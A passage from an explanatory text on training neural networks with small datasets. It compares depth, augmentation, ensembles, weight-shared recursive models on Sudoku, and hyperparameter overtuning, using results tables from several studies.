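| 100 | 31.9% | 23.3% | 32.5% | 26.6% |
| 400 | 42.5% | 31.9% | 45.5% | 38.5% |
| 1,600 | 53.9% | 44.7% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| 6,400 | 64.8% | 62.3% | 73.0% | 79.4% |
| 12,800 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 77.2% | 84.8% |

Without augmentation, the deeper network overtook the shallower one somewhere between 6,400 and 12,800 images. When shifted and mirrored copies were added, it matched the shallower one at 1,600 images, so augmentation cut the number of images it needed by a factor of at least four. On the smallest samples, it was still six or seven points behind even with augmentation.

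The two networks also differed in more than depth. The deeper one had shortcut connections, a different training method and fewer parameters (273,000 against 398,000). The researchers recorded the highest test accuracy each run reached at any point in training. An analyst would not know when to stop training to get that accuracy, so all the scores are somewhat too high.

In an earlier version of the paper, Brigato and Iocchi had reported that standard augmentation did not help. It lowered accuracy by at most 1 or 2 points on CIFAR-10, by 5 to 7 on clothing and by more than 20 on some samples of house numbers. They suspected that the networks needed longer training when the augmented images changed on every pass through the data. In the final version, they trained augmented networks for longer and chose augmentations to suit each dataset, leaving out mirror images for house numbers and clothing.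 The reversal shows that the measured benefit of a regulariser can depend heavily on the details of how it is used.

### Ensembles of shallower networks

A fixed amount of computation can be used for more layers, wider layers or several networks. Brigato and Iocchi (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Neural Ensembles for Image Classification with Small Datasets*, compared these options using residual networks on CIFAR-10. They matched the amount of arithmetic needed for one prediction and averaged accuracy over five runs.

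| Training images | One network, 110 layers | One wide network, 8 layers | Twenty networks, 8 layers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.7% | 32.1% | 34.9% |
| 500 | 43.7% | 54.6% | 58.1% |
| 1,000 | 51.2% | 62.8% | 67.0% |
| 2,500 | 63.0% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The ensemble did best at every sample size and the deepest network did worst. The same order held for a second family of networks without shortcuts, where the deepest had nine layers. This order was less clear elsewhere. On house numbers, the deeper of two single networks beat the wider one by one or two points with 500 and 1,000 images, though the ensemble beat both. With 25,000 images in 100 classes, one wide residual network did as well as the ensemble.

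Every network in the table was trained with data augmentation, and Brigato and Iocchi report that stronger augmentation did not change the outcome. Augmentation therefore did not make 110 layers worthwhile, although in the 2020 experiments it had made 20 layers worthwhile from 1,600 images upward. However, they did not tune weight decay separately for each depth, and the best value depends on depth because of compounding across layers. Part of the deep network's disadvantage could therefore come from unsuitable settings.

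They attribute this to deep networks learning more complicated functions. They measured how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. The deepest residual network was more sensitive than its wide competitor, and the ensembles were the least sensitive. Averaging reduces sensitivity because sudden jumps in one network's output rarely coincide with jumps in the others. Most of the benefit came from the first few networks, as the variance formula predicts, with the largest improvement between one network and five.

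### Depth by repeating layers

The Tiny Recursive Model in *Less is More*, the puzzle-solving network that reuses its layers, keeps a draft answer and a working state similar to scratch paper. In each cycle, it applies its two trained layers six times to update the working state and then once to update the draft. A round has three cycles, which gives an effective depth of 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers. The training set held 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, each in 1,000 versions shuffled within the rules, and the test set held 423,000 puzzles.

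| Version | Separately trained layers | Layers of computation per round | Parameters | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, repeated | 2 | 42 | 5 million | 87.4% |
| Two layers for each kind of update | 4 | 42 | 10 million | 82.4% |
| Four layers, repeated less often | 4 | 48 | 10 million | 79.5% |
| Two layers, repeated much less often | 2 | 12 | 5 million | 73.7% |

The first three versions do about the same amount of computation per round, but the two with more separately trained layers did worse. The last version has as few trained layers as the first but scored almost 14 points lower because it took too few steps. On these puzzles, more trained layers hurt and more processing steps helped. Ordinary experiments on depth can't separate these effects because they change both at once. Further repetition eventually stopped helping, and scores were 84% to 86% at 72 to 84 layers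 of computation.

Sharing weights was not enough by itself. The network also used strong weight decay and a running average of its weights during training. Without the running average it solved 79.9% of the puzzles, so averaging had about as much effect as the choice between two layers and four. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, who designed the network, suspects that repetition works because it limits overfitting, but has no theory to support this.

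Glass, Zhang and Swoboda retrained the same network in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026) and found that it could still overfit. It solved 88.3% of the test puzzles at its best point in training but 77.3% at the end, while its accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising. Their version replaces the draft and the working state with a single state, in which some parts change quickly and others slowly, and reads the answer from the slow parts. With the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation, it reached 92.1% at its best and 91.2% at the end.

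When Glass and colleagues removed the slow averaging, this network solved 99.3% of the training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles. The full version, however, improved from 91.2% to 96.7% when they quadrupled the rounds at test time, with no further training. Such extra rounds add computation but no parameters, so they can't add variance by fitting more noise.

None of these Sudoku results involved noisy outcomes, but a second task in the same study suggests how much wrong labels can reduce accuracy. The network had to find the shortest path through a maze, and the original program augmented the data by rotating or reflecting each maze together with its path. Many mazes have several equally short paths, and the altered path often broke the rule used to choose between them in the test data. When Glass and colleagues trained on these inconsistent labels, accuracy fell from 84.6% without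 augmentation to 11.7%. After they recomputed the paths, the best accuracy was 94.5%. The errors were systematic, so the experiment does not predict the effect of random noise, but it shows that weight sharing does not protect against wrong labels.

### Choosing the strength on little data

Almost every regulariser has a strength to choose, and the right value varies a great deal. In *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022), the best weight decay for the same kind of network ranged from 0.00041 on one dataset to 0.018 on another, a factor of 44. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) tried 12 values on a tenth of CIFAR-10 and found that the choice mattered much more for a transformer than for a convolutional network.

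Careful tuning helps if there are enough data for it. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) compared, across six datasets, an ordinary network with eight specialised methods for small image datasets. The ordinary network beat seven of the methods and roughly matched the eighth once its learning rate, weight decay and batch size were tuned on separate validation images.

Small datasets seldom have enough rows to choose reliably among many combinations of regularisation settings. For the arrhythmia data, Kadra and colleagues had about 90 rows to choose among as many as 760 combinations, so the search could easily pick one that scored well by chance.

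In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measured how often a search discards a setting that was better on new data for one that only looked better in validation, which they call overtuning. For example, if the default setting has an error of 25% on new data, and the search tries a setting with 20% but ends on one with 21%, it has lost a fifth of the possible improvement.

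Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the records of seven large tuning studies, leaving out runs in which tuning had brought almost no improvement at any point. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, but about 10% ended with a setting worse than the default or the first one tried. In two of the studies, more than 15% of runs ended this way. The researchers consider small datasets the main concern. Earlier work they review suggests that using cross-validation instead of a single validation set, and drawing a new random split for every setting tried, can partly reduce overtuning.

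Another remedy is to choose hyperparameters without validation data, which leaves every labelled example for training. *Twin* (2024) introduced a way to do this for the learning rate and weight decay. On four small image datasets, a ResNet-50 tuned this way averaged 76.2% accuracy, compared with 74% for the usual selection on a small validation set. For a network about a fifth of that size, the gain was only 0.3 points. Poor selection apparently harms larger networks more, although three networks are too few to establish a pattern.

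Ensembles largely avoid the problem. By the variance formula, adding another network of the same kind never increases the expected squared error, so the analyst can train as many as time allows without using held-out rows to choose the number. The analyst must still choose the depth and weight decay of the individual networks, but an unlucky choice does less harm when the networks are averaged.
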